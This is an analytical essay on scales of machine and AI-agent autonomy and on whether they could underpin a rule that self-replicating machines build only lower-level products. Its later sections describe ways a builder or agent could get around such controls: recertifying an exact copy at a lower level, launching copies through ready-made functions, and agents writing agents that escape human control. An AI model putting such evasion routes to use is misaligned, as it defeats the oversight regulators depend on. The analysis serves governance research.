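Without using any weights, a certificate could still make the limited claim that the product is no higher than its builder on any dimension and lower on at least one. A product of the construction robot that scored (5, 5, 3, 4) would qualify. The inspection robot would not, because it scores 6 for choosing actions.

Regulators who disagree about weights can all accept such a certificate, because it is available exactly when the product's total is lower than its builder's under every set of positive weights. If none of the product's marks is higher and at least one is lower, its total is lower under any such weights. If each machine is higher on some dimension, a regulator can give either one the higher total by putting enough weight on a dimension where it scores higher.

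It also remains true that every line of descent ends, because each generation lowers the plain sum of the marks by at least one. With four ten-point scales, the sum can only fall from 40 to 4, which allows a line of up to 37 machines, compared with ten on a single ten-level scale. If every machine in the longest lines built ten others, one founder could lead to more than 10³⁶ machines.

A related weakness is that the test allows near-copies. A builder with (7, 5, 3, 8) could make a product with (7, 5, 3, 7), which might be almost the same machine with one more manual step. If each product lowered one mark by one point, the line could continue for nineteen generations. Requiring a lower mark on every dimension would limit the line to two generations, because the third mark can fall only from 3 to 2 and then to 1, but only about 4% of random pairs would pass this stricter test.

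### The case for dropping levels

Some critics object to levels themselves, so better profiles do not solve the problem for them. The Defense Science Board advises the US Department of Defense, and its task force reviewed many studies of levels that the department had funded. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), urges the department to stop debating how to define levels.

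The task force found that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that the division of work between people and computers varies from one function to another. A vehicle can therefore be at several levels at once. Developers who used levels as a roadmap had concentrated on adding functions to the computer and neglected how well people and machines worked together. The task force blamed this approach for brittle designs that needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

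The Defense Science Board proposes that designers consider three things instead of levels: whom the autonomy serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission; and what the trade-offs are. For example, a computer that plans efficiently may also be slow to change a bad plan. Considering these things may lead to better designs, but they don't provide a number for ranking a product against its builder.

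A profile meets part of the board's objection because it can record several levels at once. But the board also rejects the idea that autonomy is a built-in property of a vehicle. This second objection is more serious for the descending rule, because the rule's proof gives each machine m a level L(m) that depends only on the machine. If autonomy belongs to a machine, its crew and its mission together, a change of crew can change the level. For example, the cell's level on the 1978 scale rose when the technician went home.

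The board's complaints about brittle designs and extra staff matter less here, because its task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy and judged levels as a tool for designing and buying equipment. A scale that fails at that could still help an inspector compare two finished machines.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which builds on the board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues question whether levels can do even that. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. Mistakes would have had serious consequences, so a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely and did not let them use all their abilities. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "over-trust"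 for the opposite case, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify.

They conclude that levels of autonomy are not consistently ordinal, because a machine can be low in self-sufficiency and high in self-directedness, or the reverse. Suppose a capable but closely managed rover builds a clumsy one that nobody manages. The new rover is less self-sufficient than its builder but more self-directed. A descending rule based only on self-sufficiency would allow the new rover, even though it is trusted beyond its ability. A rule based only on self-directedness would let an unmanaged rover build a far more capable one, provided that engineers managed the new rover closely.

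Bradshaw and colleagues give seven objections to levels, most of them about design. They argue, for example, that levels give designers too little information about teamwork and encourage them to treat simultaneous activities as a sequence. The objection about order matters most for the descending rule, since the rule needs ordinal numbers. It counts against any single scale that mixes the two meanings. An inspector could still rate each meaning separately, but more pairs would then be unrankable.

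An opinion piece in eVTOL News, an aviation magazine, goes further and rejects degrees of autonomy, arguing that for any given task a machine is either autonomous or supervised. The descending rule could still work with two levels. Autonomous machines could build supervised ones, supervised machines could build nothing, and no line of descent would contain more than two machines. But a technician supervises the assembly cell, so the rule would bar the cell, and most ordinary factories, from building anything.

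### Who depends on whom

In 2018, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich offered designers an alternative to levels that starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes their "interdependence analysis" as a way to work out what engineers should automate. In outline, the analyst breaks a job into parts and asks, for each part, who can do it and who needs help from whom.

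Such an analysis would produce a list of dependencies instead of a score. It would record that the assembly cell can fit parts by itself but needs the technician to clear a jam, and that the vehicle can drive by itself in traffic but may need its remote operator at a blocked street.

An inspector could try to rank machines by these lists, placing one machine below another if it needed people for everything the other needed them for, and for something more. This is another partial order, and it works only for machines that share tasks, which the cell and the vehicle do not.

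The list may be more useful without a ranking. Suppose it shows that a machine can assemble a copy of itself except for one part, which only a person can install. The machine then cannot finish a copy without a person, whatever its level. This resembles Ellery and Eiben's plan to make lunar machines depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth. But the machine must be unable to install the part, because one that only waits for permission could install it after a software change.

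### The 2018 debate

The proposal appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* about how people and automation interact. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber on the assumptions behind types and levels of automation. Kaber, who had earlier developed a set of levels with fellow engineer Mica Endsley, argued that designers need detailed accounts of how people respond at each level.

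Kaber later summarised the other contributions, several of which were critical. Cummings found levels useful to designers only for classifying systems. Naikar objected that levels describe who does what but not who can do what. Miller accepted that levels show some of the ways automation affects human performance, but thought they leave out details designers need.

Endsley defended levels as useful but incomplete, and proposed a model that uses a wider range of factors to describe how people oversee autonomous systems. Endsley's slides on the model, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, list the level of autonomy as one design choice alongside others, such as which functions to automate and when.

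Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach. He had helped write the four-function model and was now working with a "degree of automation" that combines functions and levels. He argued that simplifying parts of this model and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's concerns. According to Kaber's summary, one reason for revising it is that people's responses do not change smoothly from one level to the next. This is further evidence that the steps are uneven, which is another reason not to add them up.

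These defences concern how well people work with a machine and do not show that levels can rank a product against its builder. Cummings's concession helps the descending rule more, since a regulator mainly wants to classify machines. Naikar's objection is the most serious, because a machine that never builds without permission may still be able to build, and a scale that records only who does what cannot show this.

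Endsley's research also casts doubt on the protection a low level seems to offer. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. A technician who has watched the cell build thousands of correct vehicles may not notice when it starts on something else. The cell's rating would still reflect the technician's supervision, even though that supervision had become less effective.

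After the debate, Kaber still recommended that designers start with levels to find workable divisions of labour, then turn to the newer methods for the details. Sheridan had never meant the original levels as a design guide. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), in 2018 he gave the US road-safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that did not suit their context.

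## SAE's levels of driving automation

Car makers and regulators routinely use the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The levels run from 0 to 5. SAE treats a level as the role that the maker of a driving feature assigns to it, meaning which parts of driving the feature will do and which it will leave to a person.

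SAE International publishes its levels in a document numbered J3016. The first edition (2014) gave detailed definitions of only the top three. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a joint edition with the International Organization for Standardization, defines all six. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added full automation at the top.

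A standards catalogue also lists SAE International's September 2026 edition, which describes the levels in plainer words. Level 3, for example, was called "conditional driving automation" and is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, with a person needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. According to the catalogue entry, these descriptions do not replace the full definitions. The entry also includes a new statement that J3016 is not a safety standard.

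### The questions that separate the levels

SAE's levels cover what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching for hazards and planning manoeuvres, but not decisions about where and when to travel. A vehicle that chose its own destinations would therefore not be rated at a higher level for doing so. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, a computer that decides whether to do a job at all is at the top.

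A feature's level on the scale depends on four questions. The first is who steers and who controls the speed. At Level 1 the system does one and the driver does the other, and at Level 2 the system does both.

The second is who watches the road and responds to what happens there. The driver does this up to Level 2, and the system does it from Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, says that people who are expected to pay attention are still driving, even if the car is helping them.

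The third question is who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. The system alerts that person and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, the system must handle the situation itself, for example by parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

The last question is whether the feature has a limited operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A Level 5 feature has no such limits and can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

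| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
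| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

### Makers assign levels

In the 2021 edition, SAE International states that no practical test or set of tests can conclusively identify or verify a feature's level. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and the manufacturer assigns it based on its knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing.

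A feature therefore keeps its level when something goes wrong. A Level 3 feature stays at Level 3 even if the person who should be ready to take over falls asleep, and a Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if there is one road it cannot handle. A prototype Level 4 feature is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, because the maker intends the finished product to work without one.

On the 1978 scale, a factory could raise the assembly cell's level by sending the technician home, and so get permission to build the delivery vehicle. SAE's levels avoid this problem because they depend on the role that the design gives a person, not on whether anyone is on duty.

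A car's behaviour is poor evidence of its level. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving, although the driver remains responsible. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a fatal example from October 2025. A driver in Jiangxi Province who was using an assisted mode let go of the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car hit a broken-down lorry, killing three people. The car seemed to be driving itself during those seconds, but it was designed to rely on the driver to watch the road.

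Liability for crashes also affects which level car makers choose. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that liability passes to the manufacturer at Level 3, and that several car makers have turned to advanced Level 2 systems, which leave it with the driver.

Under the descending rule, the manufacturer is the builder. If a machine designed and made another machine, SAE's method would have the first machine choose the second one's level, and a faulty builder could choose wrongly. An inspector could read the design files and the user instructions, since SAE bases a person's role on both. But if the builder also wrote those, the inspector could check only whether the builder's account was consistent.

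### Nominal numbers

The descending rule needs ordinal numbers, but SAE International describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers do not rank features by merit, technical sophistication or the order in which they reach the market, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2.

Airport shuttles show why SAE insists that a higher level does not mean more capable technology. Some have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology.

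By Stevens's test, however, the levels are not purely nominal. If SAE swapped the numbers 2 and 4, the levels would still name six categories but would no longer run in order of how much of the driving the system does. SAE itself describes the levels as a "step-wise progression". A regulator could rely on that order, as long as nobody took a lower number to mean a less capable machine.

The entries in SAE's table are minimums. A Level 4 feature must be able to bring the vehicle to safety by itself, but a Level 3 feature may be able to do so too. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 feature that can stop safely without help in most situations but not all. It stays at Level 3, and SAE does not allow anyone to call it "partial" Level 4.

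Under the descending rule, a regulator who lets a machine build a Level 2 product wants to know that the product cannot do more than Level 2 describes. In SAE's scale, a Level 2 classification means only that the product is designed to do at least that much.

### Features rather than vehicles

SAE's levels apply to whichever feature is switched on. Each feature has exactly one level, but a car may have several features. SAE International gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. With all of these switched off, the driver is at Level 0, so the same car can operate at five different levels in a day.

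A regulator who used the level in operation at the time of inspection would get a useless answer, because a builder could deliver a product with every feature switched off and it would pass as Level 0 until its owner switched one on. Using the highest level of any installed feature would be safer, but the example car would then be rated Level 4 because of its ability to park.

This difficulty does not arise for vehicles designed to drive themselves on every trip, such as the delivery vehicle. SAE accepts that the feature and the vehicle effectively have the same level in these cases.

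### The case for SAE's levels as a model

SAE's levels have sharper boundaries than those of the other scales discussed so far. An inspector who knows how a feature is meant to work can assign it a level by answering a few questions about who does what, without weighing one mark against another. SAE also forbids fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7, because they would blur the division of work between the person and the system. The ban would suit the descending rule because it prevents the endless descent that decimal scores allow.

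Companies have not always followed the ban. Car makers in China advertised "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service, and S&P Global uses "Level 2+" for advanced driver assistance. In SAE's terms, both are Level 2 as long as the driver has to watch the road.

The other strong argument is that regulators already use the levels. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration explains them to the public in *Levels of Automation*. S&P Global describes separate United Nations regulations for Level 3 lane-keeping systems and Level 2 driver assistance. China has issued one mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4, which take effect in January and July 2027. A system's level can therefore determine which rules its manufacturer must follow and who is likely to be liable after a crash. A regulator of self-replicating machines could reasonably hope for an equally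 useful scale.

Even with sharp boundaries between levels, the descending rule would allow a machine to build a near-copy of itself. SAE would place a feature at Level 3 if it relied even occasionally on a remote person to take over after a failure. A Level 4 machine could therefore build a near-copy that needed a remote driver only for one rare fault.

### What regulators require beyond a level

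SAE's stated purposes for J3016 are to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers decide what their rules should cover, provide a framework for technical specifications, and give people a common vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) recounts that the project began with shared terms for engineers and later paid more attention to people's roles. SAE did not write J3016 as a means of approval, and the 2021 edition imposes no requirements. SAE also warns readers not to conclude that a feature is unsafe because it does not meet the definition of a certain level.

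SAE also avoids the word "autonomous". It argues that driving systems that depend on outside communication for important functions are better called cooperative, and that even the most advanced system follows algorithms and obeys its users' commands. A Level 4 certificate would therefore not show that a vehicle was autonomous in SAE's sense of the word.

A system's SAE level does not provide much of the evidence that regulators ask for. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which SAE defines as Levels 3 to 5. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety throughout a product's life, and that their test environments, including simulations, must meet strict credibility standards. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that manufacturers must show that the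 driving system "poses no unreasonable risk", monitor its performance continuously and store safety data. The forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the evidence that one version of these rules requires. A manufacturer must test the system virtually, on a track and on real roads. It must then present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely do all of the driving, and keep reporting problems after the vehicle is on sale.

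China's approach is similar. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the national standards would build on the global rules and add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association told City News Service that any software update affecting autonomous driving must now pass safety validation that includes road tests.

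In these systems, the level helps determine which rules apply, but whether the vehicle may go on the road depends on other evidence. The descending rule would rely on the level much more, because a product's level would itself determine whether a machine may build it. A regulator who copied the car industry's approach would use levels only to sort machines, and would still have to decide what evidence to require for each group.

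### The cell and the vehicle

The delivery vehicle has a Level 4 feature because it drives itself through the streets it was designed for and can stop safely by itself when something fails. Under a distinction that SAE sharpened in the 2021 edition, having a remote operator doesn't lower the vehicle's level. That edition introduced terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

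The SAE level depends mainly on whether the remote person advises the vehicle or drives it. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle meets unexpected roadworks and a remote person sends it a new path, which it then follows by itself. Almost the same thing happens when the delivery vehicle meets a blocked street. There, the vehicle is at level 5 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, down from level 9 in ordinary traffic, but it is at SAE Level 4 in both situations. It would be at SAE Level 3 if its design relied on the operator to take over driving after a failure.

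The assembly cell has no level, because J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads open to the public. Even Level 0 doesn't apply, since it describes a vehicle that a person drives. The descending rule therefore doesn't determine whether the cell may build the vehicle.

A regulator could assign a rank to machines that have no SAE level, but the test's result would then depend entirely on the rank chosen. If these machines ranked below Level 0, the cell would not be allowed to build the vehicle, but a vehicle with robot arms could build a cell. If they ranked above Level 5, the cell could build any vehicle, and so could every other machine that SAE's levels do not cover.

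Alternatively, the regulator could ask SAE's questions about assembly instead of driving. The cell moves its own arms, but the technician watches it and clears its jams, so it resembles a Level 2 feature. The vehicle, at Level 4, then ranks higher than the cell, and the rule forbids the cell from building it. This adaptation allows a comparison, but it comes from the regulator rather than SAE.

### A campus shuttle and a car

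Comparing levels can mislead even when both machines are road vehicles, because a feature at a higher level may work on far fewer roads. Suppose a small shuttle carries passengers along one route on a university campus. Nobody drives it or stands ready to take over, so its feature is at Level 4. A family car steers and controls its speed on most roads in the country, but its driver has to watch the road throughout, so its feature is at Level 2.

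The shuttle's higher number correctly describes who does the driving, but it is misleading as a guide to where each vehicle can go. The shuttle can't operate outside its campus, while the car can help its driver across a continent. If both could build vehicles, the descending rule would let the shuttle build the car but not the reverse.

S&P Global reports that Level 3 systems in Germany worked only in good weather and on approved motorways, and were limited to 60 kilometres per hour until regulators allowed higher speeds. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and regularly switched themselves off. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with its S-Class and EQS. Advanced Level 2 systems are spreading more widely because they face fewer legal hurdles.

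SAE International acknowledges that a system's role is independent of the conditions in which the system performs it, and that SAE combined the two in one set of levels for simplicity. Except at Levels 0 and 5, SAE therefore considers a description accurate only if it gives both the level and the operational design domain.

A regulator could rank machines on both level and operating conditions. Each feature is then a pair (r, D), where r is its level and D is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. One feature is lower than another if its r is no higher, its D lies entirely within the other's, and the two pairs are not identical. This partial order cannot rank the shuttle against the car, because the shuttle has the higher level but the car works on many roads where the shuttle cannot.

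The pairs of level and domain do help with ties. If the delivery vehicle works throughout the city, including on the shuttle's campus, and in every condition that the shuttle can handle, both vehicles are at Level 4 but the shuttle has the smaller domain. The rule would forbid the delivery vehicle from building the shuttle if it compared only levels, but would allow this if it compared the pairs.

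But domains, like decimal scores, can be reduced indefinitely. A Level 4 machine limited to 25 miles per hour could build one limited to 24, which could build one limited to 23½, then 23¼, and so on. If the test included the domain, the regulator would again have to set a minimum reduction or go back to comparing only the levels.

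## Autonomy levels and certificates for AI agents

SAE lets car makers choose the levels of their own features, and no test can confirm the choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang at the University of Washington define five levels for AI agents. They propose that a third party check an agent's level and issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which it may operate. This is the closest existing proposal to the certificate that the descending rule would need.

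In this scheme, an agent is a software system that contains at least one AI model and acts in an environment, such as a computer with files and a web browser.

### Five roles for the user

Each level takes its name from the user's role while the agent works. The examples date from June 2025.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
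| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit or take over the agent's part | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Approves risky actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

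Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels with an imaginary agent that is asked at each level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Its AI model, tools and environment stay the same. At Level 1, the user decides to look for reports and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 2, the user edits the agent's plan, does the data analysis and leaves the reading to the agent. At Level 3, the agent does the research but asks which areas to explore, and the user can request changes but may have no way to take over. At Level 4, the agent chooses its own data and stops only when it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format. At Level 5, it writes the whole report alone.

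An inspector can look for specific controls at each level. A Level 2 agent needs a way to pass control to the user and back. A Level 4 agent needs a way to ask for approval before consequential actions, and a Level 5 agent has only an off switch.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They separate this from capability, which they judge by performance on benchmarks. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can work unsupervised on simple tasks.

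They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day and nobody supervises its calculations.

This view makes the descending rule easier to follow, because a builder that may only make lower-level products can design one without having to find weaker technology. But a product designed to operate at a lower level can still have all of its builder's abilities.

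An agent's user is the person or AI that makes the initial request for its services. Suppose a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent then asks the chatbot to clarify something, the chatbot is still the user because it made the initial request.

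### How an agent would get a certificate

Feng and colleagues describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The model for this is the safety case, which some rules for automated driving also require.
2. The developer sends the case to a governing body and gives it access to a working version of the agent, set up privately for testing.
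3. The governing body runs its own private evaluations to find out whether the agent does what the case claims.
4. If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both.

The governing body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

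Each certificate covers one set of technical specifications, including the AI model, its prompts and its tools, in one operating environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent might need approval, and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may change how the user and the agent divide their work. If the certificate becomes invalid, the developer must repeat the procedure, although the governing body may work faster if the change is minor.

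### What certificates offer the descending rule

The autonomy certificate's most useful feature is that it gives a maximum, whereas SAE's levels are minimums. A regulator could learn from it that a product does no more than its level allows, at least under the test conditions.

The certificate also partly answers the Defense Science Board's objection that autonomy does not belong to a machine alone. It applies only to a fixed agent in a fixed environment, so two inspectors would at least be rating the same thing.

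Certificate renewal helps with upgrades after delivery, which could otherwise let a line of descent continue forever. An upgrade would invalidate the machine's certificate, and a regulator could bar machines without valid certificates from building other machines. This would work only if someone noticed the upgrade.

Other software can read the certificates, so a system could compare a builder's certificate with its product's before allowing the product to run. Feng and colleagues instead intended the certificates to help developers combine agents from different sources. They point out that a group of Level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would find them hard to steer.

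With five ranked levels, a line of descent could contain at most five agents. However, the scheme covers fewer kinds of machine than the rule does. The delivery vehicle would be at Level 4, because it contacts its remote operator only when it is stuck. The assembly cell has no level unless its fixed program includes an AI model. If an inspector rated it anyway, it would probably also be at Level 4, since the technician mainly clears jams. The rule would then forbid the cell from building the vehicle, because the two would be at the same level.

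### The least help an agent needs

A governing body needs a way to measure an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help the agent with a set of tasks. The evaluator chooses a success threshold before testing begins. In the first round the agent gets no help, and if it reaches the threshold on every main task, it is at Level 5. If it falls short, the standby user may approve or reject its actions in the next round, as at Level 4. The user helps a little more in each later round until the agent succeeds, and records the help given.

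In symbols, let sᵢ(ℓ) be the agent's success rate on task i when the user does no more than the role at level ℓ involves. The agent's level is the largest ℓ for which

sᵢ(ℓ) ≥ T for every task i.

An agent at Level 1 would have to go through all five rounds, which could be expensive. To save time, evaluators can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

The result depends heavily on the threshold and the tasks. Suppose a coding agent has these success rates:

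| User's involvement | Fix a bug | Update a website | Move a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Level 5) | 92% | 81% | 40% |
| Approvals (Level 4) | 94% | 90% | 55% |
| Advice (Level 3) | 96% | 93% | 78% |
| Shared work (Level 2) | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| User in charge (Level 1) | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Its level could then be any of the five:

| Threshold T | Bug and website only | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|
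| 75% | Level 5 | Level 3 |
| 90% | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| 95% | Level 2 | Level 1 |

Raising T or adding a task can lower an agent's level but never raise it. A governing body that demands more reliable agents will therefore assign lower levels, and under the descending rule a lower level makes a product easier to approve.

A builder could exploit this. Suppose it has a Level 4 certificate from a test that uses the first two tasks and a 90% threshold. It makes an exact copy of itself and sends the copy to another governing body, which uses the same threshold but all three tasks. The copy gets a Level 2 certificate, so the rule allows a machine to build an exact copy of itself.

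Using the same tasks and threshold for every agent would close this loophole, since exact copies should then get the same level. But it would misjudge specialists. An agent that fixes bugs all day without consulting anyone would get a low level because it would fail the database task until a person did most of the work.

### Whether the test measures design or capability

Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure finds how much it needs in order to succeed, and the two amounts can be very different.

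An agent may be able to do every task alone but have software that blocks each consequential action until the user approves it. This agent gets stuck in the first round and succeeds once the user can give approvals. The test therefore puts it at Level 4, which is correct and reflects its design.

The test also misplaces an agent that has no approval steps, never asks for help and often fails. This agent reaches the threshold only when a user takes over part of the work, so the test puts it at Level 2. Under the scheme's own definition, it belongs at Level 5 because its developers designed it to run alone. This mistake is more worrying for a regulator because it gives a low level to an unreliable agent that nobody supervises.

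The test therefore measures a mixture of freedom and capability, because an agent reaches Level 5 only if it is free to act alone and good enough to succeed. Other evaluations depend even more on capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

A governing body could reduce the problem by recording both how often the agent asked for help and how often it succeeded. The unreliable agent would then show no requests and a low success rate, and the body could certify it at Level 5 based on its design. The autonomy case could also include the code that blocks an action until the user approves. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check that needs few resources, but note that it doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact.

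### A coding agent that writes another agent

Suppose a programmer uses a Level 4 coding agent, which works alone and asks for approval only before risky actions. The coding agent writes a second agent to test its code. It edits the testing agent's plans, shares the work with it and takes over when necessary.

The coding agent both builds the testing agent and uses it, because it makes the requests. This puts the testing agent at Level 2, which the descending rule allows. But Level 2 describes how closely the coding agent is involved, and the programmer may not even know that the testing agent exists.

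The testing agent could have the same level if the programmer used it directly, but a person would then see and edit its work. A certificate that gave only the level would look the same in both cases. A regulator could require certificates to state whether the user must be a person, or it could count only approvals that trace back to a person, as with Sheridan and Verplank's levels. Feng and colleagues have good reason to include AI users, since they want to describe systems in which agents commonly work for other agents.

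A low-level builder can also make a high-level product. Suppose the programmer works with a Level 2 coding agent and asks for an agent that watches a server and repairs faults at night without waking anyone. They plan it together, the programmer edits the code, and the product is at Level 5. The coding agent has stayed within its level, because Level 2 describes how it works with the programmer and doesn't limit what they make. The descending rule would forbid this product, even though a person requested it and helped write it.

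The rule would allow a Level 5 agent to write a near-copy of itself that asks for approval before deleting files. An inspector could reasonably put the copy at Level 4. That copy could write a Level 3 agent that also asks for the user's preferences. The Level 3 agent could write a Level 2 agent that lets the user edit its work and take control, which could then write a Level 1 agent that waits for the user's instruction before every action. All five agents would have the same AI model, tools and ability to write agents. The sequence would end at Level 1 only because the rule forbids a Level 1 agent from building another.

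Feng and colleagues recognise that one approval step may change very little. They conclude that a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a Level 4 agent that can do so once its user gives a simple approval. They also ask how designers can stop users from approving actions without thinking.

The scheme does not clearly classify an agent that starts building without a request. Such an agent has no user, because the scheme defines a user as whoever makes the initial request. Level 5 is the closest fit, but it also includes agents that do nothing until someone gives them a job.

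Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, makes the related objection that the five levels treat autonomy as a matter of interface design for particular tasks and leave out sustained self-directed behaviour. Presgraves proposes removing every trigger, including user requests, schedules and outside events, and observing whether the system still does anything. Each system gets one score out of 5 for its behaviour in use and another for when it is idle. The coding agent Claude Code scored 2.29 in use and 0.57 when idle, and all its idle activity came from schedules that users had set.

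Of the six systems, only Airi, a companion system, stayed active without triggers. Presgraves developed Airi and did all the ratings alone, so this result is weak evidence. The test could still be useful for self-replicating machines, because an agent that builds only on request is easier to stop than one that starts by itself.

### Two scales closer to capability

Earlier scales for AI tied autonomy more closely to what a system can do. In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published levels of autonomy alongside their levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, the AI goes from being a tool to a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent, and the higher levels become achievable as AI grows more capable.

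The two scales use "consultant" differently, which can cause confusion. At Level 2 of Morris's scale, the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. At Level 3 of Feng's scale, the consultant is a person who advises an AI that leads the work.

The descending rule needs a lower autonomy level to mean a less able machine. But capability does not determine autonomy exactly, because people can choose to use a very capable system merely as a tool. Presgraves describes Morris's levels as human choices about deployment. A low level on this scale therefore does not show that a machine is unable to build.

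Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. From the bottom, their levels are:

- Simple processor: the model produces output but doesn't affect what the program does next.
- Router: the model chooses between paths that developers have written.
- Tool call: the model chooses a function and the inputs to it.
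- Multi-step agent: the model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues single out the top level because of its security risks. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A top-level agent writes and runs its own code, which can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents that write and run code beyond predefined limits, since such agents might override human control.

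This scale comes closer than the others to tracking an agent's ability to build other agents, because one software agent builds another by writing and running code. A coding agent that does both is at the top level. Under the descending rule, it could build at most a multi-step agent, which cannot write and run new code. The chain of agents building agents would normally end there, and even a faulty product would lack the usual means of building another agent.

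A multi-step agent could get around this limit if developers gave it a ready-made function that launches a copy of the agent, since it could then multiply without writing any code. An agent could also write the code for another agent and leave a person or a separate program to run it. To prevent this, an inspector would have to check what each of the agent's functions does, as well as how much of the program the model controls.

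The scale would also restrict ordinary software work. Coding agents that edit files and run tests are now common products, and many would share the top level. The rule would forbid any of these from building another, however much their abilities differed. If developers strictly followed Mitchell and colleagues' advice, the rule would rarely matter, because few agents would be able to write and run other agents.

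### Adoption in 2026

Some organisations have begun to use agent levels, mainly to sort systems by risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng's five levels in a risk assessment from the Responsible AI Institute. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. The assessment also scores twelve other dimensions, such as whether people can undo the agent's actions and whether the agent controls other agents. A high score on any one of these puts the agent in the top risk tier, even if its autonomy level is low.

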